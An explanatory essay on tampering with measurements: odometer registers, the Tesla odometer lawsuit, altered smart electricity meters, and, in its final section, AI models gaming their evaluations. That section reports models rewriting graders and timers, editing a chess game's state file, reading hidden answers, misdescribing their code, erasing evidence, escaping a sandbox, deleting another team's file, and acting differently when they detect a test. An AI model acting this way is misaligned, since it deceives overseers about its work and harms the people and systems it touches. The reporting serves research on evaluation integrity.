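Belgium passed its law on mileage information in 2004, and Car-Pass, a non-profit founded by car industry and motorists' associations, has operated since the end of 2006. It receives no subsidy and funds itself by selling its documents at a price the government sets.

Any business that services, repairs or inspects a vehicle must send Car-Pass the odometer reading afterwards. This includes garages, body shops, tyre centres and stations that carry out compulsory roadworthiness inspections. Since 2024, businesses have also had to describe the work they did. Manufacturers have had to send readings from their internet-connected cars four times a year since 2020, newmobility.news' *Car-Pass* (2024) reports.

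In 2025, Car-Pass received about 23 million readings from 14,597 businesses. Garages and other trade businesses sent 44 percent of them, inspection stations 28 percent, and connected cars 22 percent. About 94 percent of vehicles in active use had at least one new reading that year, and the average active vehicle had 20 on file. Professionals who look up a car's history also supply its current mileage, which added 524,075 readings.

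Anyone who sells a used car or light van in Belgium, including a private seller, must give the buyer a Car-Pass no more than two months old. It lists the vehicle's dated odometer readings, maintenance history and any open safety recalls. A buyer who doesn't receive one can cancel the sale and get a full refund. The buyer still has to read the document and decide what the car is worth, because the register does not set the price or block the sale. In a survey that Car-Pass commissioned, 65 percent of recent buyers said they had consulted the document before buying.

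An invented car shows what a buyer would see.

| Date | Source of the reading | Odometer |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Dealer, first service | 21,400 km |
| June 2021 | Tyre centre | 68,900 km |
| May 2023 | Inspection station | 113,200 km |
| April 2025 | Garage, brake repair | 158,700 km |
| February 2026 | Inspection before sale | 96,300 km |

The last reading is 62,400 km below the one before it, so at least one of the two is wrong. The four earlier readings rise steadily, at about 1,900 km a month, so a typing error in April 2025 is unlikely. At that rate, the car would have covered about 178,000 km by February 2026, which means somebody has removed about 82,000 km, more than the gap between the last two readings. Car-Pass's official figures also measure each rollback from the previous recorded reading, which leaves out any distance driven since then, so its average of 79,379 km for 2025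 is probably too low.

A lower reading can also have an innocent cause, such as a clerk's mistake or a replaced instrument, and Car-Pass calls its cases "(highly) probable" fraud. A long series of readings also helps to identify mistakes. If the April 2025 figure had been a mistake, it would have stood out from the readings before and after it.

The seller can alter the odometer but not the readings that a tyre centre and an inspection station sent to the register years ago. Those businesses had no stake in the later sale and recorded the mileage as part of other work. Belgian buyers get the same protection as the farmers in Churu who had copies of weather station data, but without having to make the copies themselves. A log of an AI model's training that the model could not rewrite would follow the same principle.

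### What happened to the fraud

Car-Pass says that new cases of tampering fell by almost 98 percent, from more than 60,000 a year to 1,466 in 2025. The starting figure must be an estimate, because nobody could have counted cases this way before the register existed. The later figures leave out any fraud that the readings don't reveal. Even so, undetected fraud would have to be many times the detected amount to cancel out a fall of that size, which is unlikely for domestic cars with 20 readings each.

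Most of the fall happened in the first decade. Figures from the sources above and two Brussels Times articles, *Speedometer fraud almost entirely vanishes in Belgium* and *Car-Pass posts another record year* (2025), show little change since then.

| Year | Detected cases | Average rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,197 | 70,460 km |
| 2023 | 1,640 | 70,000 km |
| 2024 | 1,411 | Nearly 100,000 km |
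| 2025 | 1,466 | 79,379 km |

The largest of the remaining cases in 2025 was a 2010 Mercedes whose odometer reading dropped from 562,690 km to 192,030 km. It was a domestic car, so the buyer's own document would contradict the reading the seller was trying to pass off. Some sellers may not know how the register works, or may hope that the buyer won't look.

A stable count is also hard to interpret. Car-Pass has gained data sources over the decade, including connected cars and manufacturers' records for imports, so it should be detecting a larger share of the fraud. If it is, the true number of cases has kept falling while the detected number stayed level.

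### Imported cars and missing histories

Car-Pass can detect a rollback only if someone has already recorded a higher reading. If the invented car had come from abroad without any history, its first entry would be 96,300 km, which would look ordinary for a seven-year-old car. Later readings would rise from there and make the false figure look more credible.

Imports are therefore the main gap. In 2025 they accounted for 12.7 percent of the documents Car-Pass issued but 37 percent of the fraud it detected. Car-Pass had foreign readings for only a little over half of the imported cars. If all 543 cases detected among imports involved cars with foreign readings, the fraud rate in that group was close to 1 percent, about eight times the domestic rate. The rate among the other imports is unknown, and could well be higher, since a dishonest trader has good reason to prefer a car without a recorded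 history.

Belgium's experience with the Netherlands suggests that sharing data would close much of this gap. Belgium exchanges odometer readings with the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW. Chini reported in *More fraud with secondhand cars in Belgium* that cars from the Netherlands made up 38 percent of all detected cases at the time, and that fraud involving them had fallen by 58 percent in two years. In *Exchange of odometer readings between EU member states urgently needed*, Car-Pass later put the fall at 90 percent within a few years.

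The Dutch share was probably high mainly because Car-Pass could check imports from the Netherlands, rather than because of anything Dutch traders did differently. The fall is better evidence, although some of the fraud may have moved to cars from countries that didn't share readings. Since 2020, manufacturers have had to supply the mileage from their own databases when a car enters Belgium, which provides readings for cars from some of those countries. But temporary connection problems with several manufacturers slightly reduced the number of these readings in 2025.

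Car-Pass could also receive fewer domestic readings. Flanders is reforming its vehicle inspections, and Car-Pass has warned that this could significantly affect its work, since inspection stations supply more than a quarter of its readings.

### European Union rules

In April 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the EU's directive on roadworthiness testing to give all member states a system much like Belgium's. Inspection stations and garages would have to record a vehicle's mileage in a national register each time they worked on it, and manufacturers would report readings from connected cars every three months. Consumers could see the history before buying, and member states would have to exchange their data.

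The European Parliament had called for such measures in 2018. In December 2025 the member states' transport ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, backed a scheme like Car-Pass but rejected the Commission's proposal for annual inspections of cars over ten years old. newmobility.news' *Europe agrees to adopt Belgian Car-Pass system to combat odometer fraud* (2025) quotes the Belgian transport minister, Jean-Luc Crucke, as saying that Europe had "officially opted" for the system. That was premature, because the ministers had settled only the Council's position, and the Council and the Parliament still had to agree on a final text. Car-Pass expected them to adopt it during 2026.

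New registers will take time to become useful. A country starting its first register has no earlier readings for the cars already on its roads, so any odometer already turned back will enter the register at its false value. Mileage checks on cars from outside the EU would still depend on whatever records the manufacturer had.

### The Tesla lawsuit

A mileage register also relies on the odometer having measured distance correctly until somebody tampered with it. All 20 readings for a typical Belgian car come from the same odometer. If that odometer ran 15 percent fast from the start, the readings would still rise smoothly, so nothing in the register would look wrong.

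The manufacturer is most likely to gain from an odometer that runs fast, because it pays for warranty repairs. If the odometer ran 15 percent fast, a 50,000-mile warranty would end after about 43,500 real miles. The manufacturer also designs the odometer and writes the warranty.

In February 2025 Nyree Hinton, the owner of a 2020 Model Y in Los Angeles, sued Tesla in a proposed class action on behalf of buyers in California. The complaint, *Hinton v. Tesla Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that Tesla knowingly overstates mileage, or at least tolerates large errors in its own favour. It says the odometer relies on energy use and predictive algorithms instead of measuring distance directly. Hinton makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

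Hinton bought the car secondhand in December 2022, with 36,772 miles on the odometer, and says the inflated readings ended the basic warranty early. According to *Tesla Odometer Lawsuit Alleges Accuracy is Missing*, the suit alleges that the odometer overstated mileage by 15 to 117 percent, based on comparisons with Hinton's other vehicles, compared with an industry tolerance of 4 percent. Reuters' *Tesla speeds up odometers to avoid warranty repairs, US lawsuit claims* (2025) reports that the claim is also based on Hinton's driving history.

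These comparisons are weak evidence, because nobody drives two cars over exactly the same distance. In one of them, reported by Fortune, the car logged 72 miles a day when Hinton drove only 20 to work and back. That would be an overstatement of 260 percent, more than double the top of the suit's range. Extra trips are a more likely explanation than an odometer that counted more than three miles for every mile driven.

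Tesla denies the allegations. In the reply set out in *Tesla Says Odometer Lawsuit is Inaccurate and Requires Dismissal*, the company says its odometers use ordinary parts from outside suppliers and no GPS data, energy figures or predictive algorithms. The original complaint relied on a Tesla patent that mentions energy consumption. Tesla answered that the patent covers software for planning charging stops, and says the plaintiffs then removed the patent from the complaint but kept the conclusions drawn from it.

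Tesla's best evidence comes from a joint inspection of Hinton's car at the premises of the plaintiffs' expert. The car has front and rear motors, and each drive unit counts its motor's revolutions with sensors separate from the odometer's. The counts, converted into distance, were as follows.

| Source | Miles |
|---|---|
| Front drive unit | 68,490.65 |
| Odometer | 68,574 |
| Rear drive unit | 68,695.92 |

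Tesla told the court that the odometer and the front and rear revolution counts were all within 0.2 percent of each other. The front and rear counts actually differ by 0.3 percent, but the odometer is within 0.2 percent of each, far below the error of at least 15 percent that the suit alleges. An odometer that added miles for aggressive driving or high energy use should have differed from the revolution counts by much more.

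The three figures are less independent than Tesla suggests. Converting revolutions into miles requires an assumed tyre size, and if that were wrong, all three could be wrong together. But a 15 percent error from this source would be very large and easy to find by driving a known distance. Tesla says the plaintiffs declined its offers of a new car to test on a track and an inspection of the car of Anthony Leon, who had joined the suit. This is Tesla's account in a court filing, but the figures from the inspection are specific, and the plaintiffs' expert could dispute them.

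Tesla has asked the federal court in central California to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent the plaintiffs from filing the same claims again (John, *Tesla asks court to dismiss odometer manipulation class action lawsuit*, March 2026). No ruling on the request had appeared by early December 2026.

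## Smart electricity meters that under-reported use

In Malta, customers lowered their electricity bills by paying the power company's own technicians for smart meters altered to record less use. The case became public in February 2014 and involved an estimated 1,000 of these meters, which can send readings to the company without a visit. Four years earlier, the FBI had described a similar scheme in Puerto Rico and said it could cost the utility $400 million a year, though that figure looks too high compared with the utility's accounts. A utility can detect missing electricity by comparing the amount it sends into a line with the total on its customers' meters, but this comparison does not show which meter is wrong.

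### From current to bill

An electricity meter measures voltage and current many times a second and multiplies them to get the power being used. It adds up that power over time to get the energy used, in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A heater that draws 10 amps at 230 volts uses 2.3 kilowatts, so in three hours it adds 6.9 kWh to the total.

A smart meter also transmits the total. In Malta, it sends a reading every day through the power lines to a central system, according to the National Audit Office's *Smart and RF meters' contribution to more accurate and timely utilities billing* (2021). The billing company, ARMS, then calculates the customer's use, applies the tariff and issues a bill, usually every two months. A household that uses 1,000 kWh at 15 cents each should be billed €150. If somebody has altered the meter to record only 400 kWh, the bill is €60, even though every step after the measurement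 is correct.

Before smart meters, an employee had to visit to read the meter, and could notice a busy restaurant that seemed to use almost no electricity. In Malta, the employees' hand-held devices once helped by marking each reading as normal, high or low compared with earlier ones. The devices lost this function when the billing software changed, and ARMS told auditors in 2012 that new devices had restored it.

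However, the visit was not a strong check. Maltese customers received only two bills a year based on actual readings, with estimates in between, and an altered meter can look normal. Remote reading of most Maltese meters was not due to start until the end of 2013, nearly three years after technicians had installed at least one altered meter. Many customers with altered meters were therefore probably still getting visits, so remote reading can't fully explain what happened in Malta.

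Automatic readings have not made visits by meter readers unnecessary. 80 percent of Malta's electricity bills in 2020 used automatic readings, but ARMS employed 43 meter readers that year, up from 30 in 2012. The auditors doubted that it needed so many, but agreed that meter readers help verify the data and can investigate suspicious readings.

### The FBI's estimate for Puerto Rico

In 2009, a Puerto Rican utility asked the FBI to help investigate widespread power theft that it linked to its smart meters. The FBI sent a bulletin to selected people in the industry and law enforcement in May 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2012), a security news site, later obtained the bulletin and published extracts.

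The FBI, citing confidential sources, said it believed that employees of the utility and former employees of the meter manufacturer were altering meters for cash and training others to do the same. They charged $300 to $1,000 for a household meter and about $3,000 for a commercial one. An altered meter typically cut the bill by 50 to 75 percent. It still recorded some use, so it appeared to be working. The FBI thought remote reading made the fraud very hard to detect.

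The bulletin was the first known report of criminals compromising smart meters. Because it was an intelligence assessment, its account of who was responsible is a suspicion, not a court finding. The bulletin did not name the utility, but KrebsOnSecurity identified it as the Puerto Rico Electric Power Authority (PREPA), because no other power company on the island had nearly enough business to lose $400 million a year. PREPA did not respond to the site's questions.

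PREPA's accounts can be used to check the $400 million figure. *Darkness Visible* (Marxuach, 2010), a study of the utility's finances, found that PREPA lost or could not account for 3,247 million kWh in the 2009 fiscal year, or 14.9 percent of the electricity it had generated or bought. At the average price, that electricity was worth $699 million. But some of it was lost as heat in the wires and transformers. Siemens PTI's *Integrated Resource Plan, Addendum I* (2015), a planning study for PREPA, put those losses at 7.9 percent. If the same share applied in 2009, that leaves about 7 percent of the supply, worth roughly $330 million, to cover every kind of theft as well as billing errors. Altered smart meters could therefore hardly have cost $400 million that year.

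The utility's own spot check also suggests a lower figure. Inspectors found tampering in about 10 percent of the meters they examined. If 10 percent of all customers had altered meters, used an average amount of electricity and underpaid by 50 to 75 percent, PREPA would have lost about $210 million to $320 million a year, given its revenue of $3.99 billion. The true loss would be smaller if the inspectors had started with suspicious customers, and larger if the altered meters belonged mainly to big businesses.

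The FBI wrote that losses "could reach" $400 million, which may have been a projection of how far the fraud could spread. PREPA itself expected its programme against theft to bring in far less, $50 million a year. Total theft could have been higher than that, since no utility expects to recover everything. A loss in the hundreds of millions is possible, but the accounts do not support the FBI's figure as an estimate of what PREPA was already losing.

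### The altered meters in Malta

Malta's energy minister, Konrad Mizzi, announced on 11 February 2014 that the government had uncovered a "well organised racket" in altered smart meters. Enemalta, the national power company, had begun an internal investigation in May 2013 and had suspended three employees. The Malta Independent's *Government busts smart meter tampering racket* (2014) reports that some of the meters were sent to Italy for inspection by Enel, whose metering technology Enemalta uses. Enel found nothing wrong with them at first, and the tampering was discovered only after further investigation.

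MaltaToday's *Tampered smart meters* reports that the usual figure of 1,000 meters is an estimate that officials never fully confirmed. Enemalta's chief executive said about 60 percent of the meters belonged to businesses, but the minister had earlier put the number of business meters at 200.

Mizzi said that electricity theft cost Enemalta around €30 million a year, but that figure covers all electricity theft in Malta. The case reported in MaltaToday's *Fourteen Enemalta clients charged with stealing €93,000 in electricity* is a better guide to the cost of the altered meters. Prosecutors accused fourteen customers of stealing €93,000 worth of electricity between them, an average of about €6,600 each. If those customers were typical, 1,000 altered meters would have cost Enemalta about €6.6 million over the whole time they were in use.

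Customers testified that they had paid between €1,200 and €5,200 for an altered meter, according to MaltaToday's *Enemalta customers paid up to €5,200 for tampered smart meters*. Some bought through middlemen. One middleman, a civil protection worker who offered the meters from shop to shop, received a suspended prison sentence and a €12,565 fine (MaltaToday, *Meter tampering go-between handed tough sentence*).

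The courts sent several Enemalta employees to prison. The first, a technician, admitted tampering with around 250 meters and received two years, according to The Malta Independent's *Man jailed two years for tampering with smart meters* (2014). A second employee received the same sentence for only ten meters. The magistrate said that such behaviour by public officers could destroy trust in the public service, according to MaltaToday's *Second Enemalta employee jailed over bribery*. A third man, who changed his plea to guilty during the proceedings, received 30 months and a €10,000 fine, according to Camilleri's *Former Enemalta technician jailed for thirty months for installing rigged smart meters* (2015).

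The government gave most customers six weeks to avoid prosecution by coming forward, paying what they owed with interest and a penalty, and providing information about the employees they had bribed. MaltaToday reported that 428 applied (*428 consumers apply for energy theft amnesty*). The prime minister, Joseph Muscat, said he did not want a "witch-hunt". The government also said it knew who the customers were, but Cordina (2014), in *Smart meter scandal*, asked whether it was bluffing. The amnesty helped investigators because bribery usually leaves no record except in the memories of the people involved. It was also generous to customers who had knowingly paid for false readings, given that honest customers had paid their bills in full.

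Enemalta's former head of accounts was among those who did not settle. He had an altered meter at his home from February 2011 until 2014, and it cut his recorded use by more than half. A relative who worked at Enemalta had arranged for the technician in the 250-meter case to install it. The magistrate found it hard to believe that an accountant had not noticed and gave him a suspended sentence, according to MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta head of accounts used tampered smart meter*.

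### Tampering by the people who install the meter

Enemalta had looked into possible tampering two years before the scandal. Local media reported in 2012 that customers could get meters with built-in lower rates, which is close to what the technicians were selling. Enemalta told the country's auditors that the reports were untrue and that its technology made this impossible, according to the National Audit Office's *ARMS Ltd. Follow-up to the 2011 Auditor General Report* (2012).

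The auditors had no metering specialist and did not verify Enemalta's answers independently. They sent the company several tampering methods they had found on the internet, and Enemalta said that some would not work on its meters and that others would leave a trace. This was a reasonable exercise, but it covered only methods that anyone could look up and did not test whether the staff who installed the meters could tamper with them.

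Enemalta also described protections built into the meters, electronic logs and surprise inspections. These work best against customers, who have no legitimate reason to open a meter. A technician does have a reason to handle the meter, knows what an inspector will look for, and may even be the person the company sends to inspect it. Some of the technicians in Malta were responsible for the tampering, whereas the Colorado ranchers had to damage rain gauges that belonged to somebody else, and technicians found the damage.

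A check on installers therefore has to use data they can't change and be done by people who don't work with them. ARMS had customers' bills from before the new meters arrived, which were useful in much the same way as the earlier entries in an odometer register. It could have compared each customer's use before and after the meter was changed, and grouped the results by technician. One household may halve its use for an innocent reason, such as children leaving home, but the same drop at dozens of addresses with the same installer would be very suspicious.

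The auditors had recommended in 2011 that ARMS analyse its customer data statistically, though mainly to improve its service, and ARMS declined. It had also not set up a planned unit to find unbilled electricity, which the auditors considered critical for detecting meter fraud.

### Comparing supply with readings

The World Bank divides the electricity that a utility supplies but is not paid for into technical and non-technical losses. Technical losses occur naturally, mainly as heat in wires and transformers. Non-technical losses consist mostly of theft, unpaid bills and record-keeping errors. An energy balance estimates how much electricity has gone unrecorded on a particular line.

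First, the utility measures the energy entering the line with its own meter at the substation. It subtracts the expected loss in the wires to find how much should have reached customers. It then adds up all the customers' readings for the same period and compares the two totals. Here is an invented example for a line with 100 customers.

| Step | kWh in one month |
|---|---|
| Energy sent into the line | 100,000 |
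| Expected technical loss (6 percent) | 6,000 |
| Energy that should reach customers | 94,000 |
| Sum of customers' readings | 89,000 |
| Unexplained gap | 5,000 |

The substation meter works as an independent check, because altering a customer's meter does not change it. But the gap would be the same if one shop's meter recorded 5,000 kWh too little, if ten homes' meters each recorded 500 kWh too little, or if somebody had connected a building to the line without any meter. If d₁ is the amount missing from the first customer's reading, d₂ the amount missing from the second's, and so on, the balance says only that

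d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀ = 5,000

This is one equation with 100 unknowns, so it can't identify the customer. Even the total is uncertain, because the utility has to estimate the technical loss. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Power Lost* gives average losses of 6 to 8 percent in rich countries, most of them technical. If the wires in the example really lost 8 percent, the gap would shrink from 5,000 kWh to 3,000.

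PREPA's figures have this problem. It estimated its technical losses and attributed the rest to non-technical causes. Its technical estimate was 7.9 percent on four dates between July 2013 and January 2015, while the non-technical share moved between 4.6 and 6.3 percent. Any change in technical losses over that period would have looked like a change in theft or billing.

A balance for a whole country is even harder to act on. Enemalta told the auditors in 2012 that its system compared the total billed with the total generated and raised an alarm if they differed. That year, Enemalta's unexplained losses reached 200 million kWh, or 9.25 percent of supply, the highest share between 2009 and 2019. This was good evidence of a large problem, but Enemalta could not tell from it which of 267,440 accounts to investigate.

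Losses fell to 0.78 percent in 2016, then rose to 1.42 percent by 2019. Removing the altered meters explains only a small part of the fall. Annual losses dropped by 169 million kWh between 2013 and 2016. To account for that drop, 1,000 altered meters would each have had to leave 169,000 kWh a year unrecorded, more than 20 times the average supply per account. Enemalta had also connected 94 percent of accounts to the remote system by the end of 2014, which would have reduced billing errors as well as theft. The government introduced tougher fines too, according to The Malta Independent (2014).

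Smart meters can therefore create a new way to steal electricity and still reduce theft overall. Greentech Media's *FBI Finds Smart Meter Hacking Surprisingly Easy* notes that the switch to smart meters had ended decades of widespread theft at some utilities.

### Finding the customer

A utility can narrow the search by adding meters along the line. If it divides the 100 customers into ten groups and measures the supply to each, a gap caused by one shop will appear in only one group. Each extra meter costs money, though, and needs its own estimate of technical losses.

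Daily readings help too. If the shop's meter records exactly half of what the shop uses, the amount missing each day equals the shop's reading, so the gap grows on busy days and almost disappears when the shop closes. The utility can look for the customer whose readings rise and fall with the gap. This works less well if several meters are wrong or if two shops keep the same hours.

Software can also search customers' records for unusual patterns, but when theft is rare, even a low false-alarm rate leads to many wasted visits. Suppose a country has 300,000 meters, of which 1,000 have been altered to record too little, and a program flags 90 percent of the altered meters and 5 percent of the unaltered ones. It will flag 900 altered meters and 14,950 unaltered ones, so about 94 percent of visits to flagged meters will find no tampering. If 10 percent of meters were altered, as in the Puerto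 Rican spot check, about two-thirds of the meters the program flagged would be altered.

Malta's water meters are a real example of this. ARMS classed a water meter as "stopped" if it gave the same reading at least twice in a row, which also happens when a house is empty. In 2020 it issued 205,891 bills in this category, 12 percent of all water bills, which the auditors estimated covered about 34,000 meters. When ARMS and the water company reviewed the data, they listed only 17,928 meters for inspection. A programme to replace old meters may explain some of the difference, but the auditors concluded that far fewer meters had stopped than were billed as stopped.

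An energy balance makes such a program more useful by narrowing the search to lines with an unexplained gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity metered. On a line like this with 100 customers, a false-alarm rate of 5 percent means about five unnecessary visits, which a utility can easily afford.

Someone still has to inspect smart meters for tampering. In September 2025, investigators visited a dairy factory in La Altagracia province in the Dominican Republic and found deliberate tampering with its metering system. ensegundos.do's *Fraude eléctrico en fábrica de lácteos provoca pérdidas anuales* (2025) reports that the power company Edeeste worked on the case with a specialised prosecutor's office and the electricity regulator. They estimated the unbilled electricity at 231,670 kWh and the annual loss at RD$2.27 million.

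That is about as much electricity as 30 average Maltese accounts received in 2013, so a utility with few inspectors has good reason to start with its largest customers. Enemalta has made these customers easier to monitor by increasing the share of their meters it can read remotely from 71 percent in 2017 to 96 percent by 2020.

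## AI systems that altered their own scores

The technicians in Malta could alter electricity meters because their job gave them access. An AI model that writes software often has similar access, because it works on the same computer as the tests, timers and grading programs that score it. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models, found models changing these programs instead of doing their tasks. By December 2026, a comparison of 20 models had found cheating in under 1 percent to over 60 percent of runs, depending on the model, but these rates include much more than altered scores.

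Reports of AI "cheating" often mix up three kinds of behaviour. A model alters the measurement if it changes the test, the timer, the grading program or the data they read. It exploits a badly specified task if it leaves the measurement alone but gets the score in a way the designers failed to rule out, such as looking up the answer. The third kind is doing the work badly, or not as instructed, without saying so. Only the first is like cutting the wires of a rain gauge, and locking the grading program would not prevent the other two.

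### METR's tests of o3

METR gave models tasks in software development and AI research. It had first tested the tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear and cheating was difficult. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) focuses on OpenAI's o3 model but reports similar behaviour from OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In one task, o3 had to write a program that did a calculation as fast as possible. The grading system timed the program and compared its result with a correct answer that the system had already worked out. o3's program exploited a weakness in the task by finding that answer and returning it. The program also altered the measurement itself by interfering with the timer, so that it appeared to take almost no time.

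Two other cases are simpler to classify. In one, o3 changed how the grading program compared results, so that any answer counted as equal to the correct one. In the other, on a set of programming contest problems, it replaced the evaluator with a stand-in that always reported success. In both cases, o3 altered the measurement, because the score no longer depended on what it submitted.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which works out to about 30 percent of runs or more. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR's main suggested explanation is that models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to get around and may have prompted them to try. The RE-Bench tasks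 may also have been harder.

These rates cover more than successful tampering. In many runs, o3 wrongly assumed that the answers to the contest problems were stored on the machine and wrote code to read them. METR counted these runs as reward hacking, although the searches couldn't have changed the score. On the other hand, METR left out a task in which models used forbidden operations, because the models might have forgotten the rule. METR also thinks it may have missed a good deal of cheating, since each of its two methods for finding suspicious runs overlooked cases that the other caught.

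METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the timed task was what the user had intended, and o3 answered "no" every time. This shows that o3 could recognise the plan as cheating when asked, but not that any such judgement played a part when it produced the plan. On some other tasks, o3 consistently answered that its cheating was what the user had intended.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added different instructions to one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Most responses still did when the instructions said to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, 14 of the 20 responses contained a plan to cheat. METR concedes that o3 could probably detect that the scenario was contrived.

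People who did the same tasks earned money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. This comparison makes people look slightly more honest than they were, because they had simpler ways to cheat and a few of them used one. For example, they could start the clock late, which also alters a measurement.

o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR takes the behaviour as a sign that cheating had paid off during o3's training, on tasks that were probably similar. That is a reasonable inference, but stronger evidence comes from researchers who could watch the training itself.

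### Classifying other cases

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program they had no real chance of beating. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 never won a normal game but hacked the game's software in 88 percent of its runs. It edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. An older model, o1-preview, attempted to hack the game in 36 percent of 123 runs.

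Editing the file is better described as altering the measurement, because the file was the game's own record of the position. Ward instead describes it as pursuing the given objective by a route that nobody had meant to leave open, which would make this a case of a badly specified task.

Most cheating on cybersecurity tests exploits loopholes rather than tampering with the score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes 22 models attempting 23 tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text, called a flag. When the models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1 percent of passes involved it. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the testing system's files. The flags they submitted were correct, and the grading program checked them correctly. But the average pass rate of 41.5 percent greatly overstated the models' skill, because they solved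 only 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating.

An AI system that exploits a loophole to get a score can do far more damage than altering the score. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article from a Ukrainian technology site, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents got out of a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. The break-in matters more as an act against another company than for its effect on the test.

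Cheating is harder to spot when the model misreports its work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examines runs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed wrong at first because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed slightly from those in the descriptions, by enough to change what the solutions did. The model had cheated, and its false descriptions nearly led a human reader to overrule a correct grade.

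Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* covers a similar case from METR's later research. An internal OpenAI model was told to use particular software for a task. It ignored the instruction and added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its conclusion. Erasing the evidence tampered with a record that an overseer might have used, although the model did not change a score. METR's researchers did not think that any of the models could hide such behaviour on a large scale.

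### Rates in late 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the AI security company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, provides the widest recent comparison. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from InternetUA.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
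| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer together with reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary, so these rates don't measure score tampering alone. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent had exploited an incomplete instruction, but the measurement was accurate because the space really was free.

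The same models can have quite different cheating rates in different tests. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 each had a rate of 4.1 percent in Gray Swan's tests, but on a benchmark that peralice's group is developing, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30 percent of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10 percent. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on how tempting the tasks are and how carefully someone checks for cheating. Earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, had found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs, far below what Kouremetis found. To make the counting more reliable, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one.

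Some models also behave differently when they have reason to think they are being tested. peralice added one line to a task's instructions, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on that task fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

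In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. In 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, signs inside the model indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until someone measures that effect, a low rate of cheating in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary use than it appears.

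Developers' own summaries tend to use broader measures. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Both judgements could be right even if a model occasionally altered its scores.

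### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

The first experiments on tampering in training found it to be very rare. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained an Anthropic model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to falsifying a checklist. They then gave the model a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit a mock version of the program that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 runs, or about 0.14 percent, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model that had not been through the series never edited its reward in 100,000 runs.

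The model clearly altered the measurement in these cases, but the setting was artificial and the model is now several generations old. The experiment remains useful because it showed that training a model on mild forms of gaming could lead to tampering it had not been trained to do.

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). The researchers took a model that had not yet had any safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its production models, choosing tasks whose tests were vulnerable to these cheats. The model learned to make the tests report success whether or not its code worked, which is measurement tampering in the strict sense.

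Around the time the model began to cheat regularly, it also started doing worse on tests of other behaviour that it hadn't been trained on. Its reasoning included plans to appear well behaved while pursuing other goals, and it went along with requests from fictional attackers. When the researchers asked it to help write software that detects reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs.

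After standard safety training, which relies on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Three remedies worked better. Preventing the cheating kept the other misbehaviour from appearing, and so did safety training on a wider variety of situations. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. The model then cheated in more than 99 percent of runs, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

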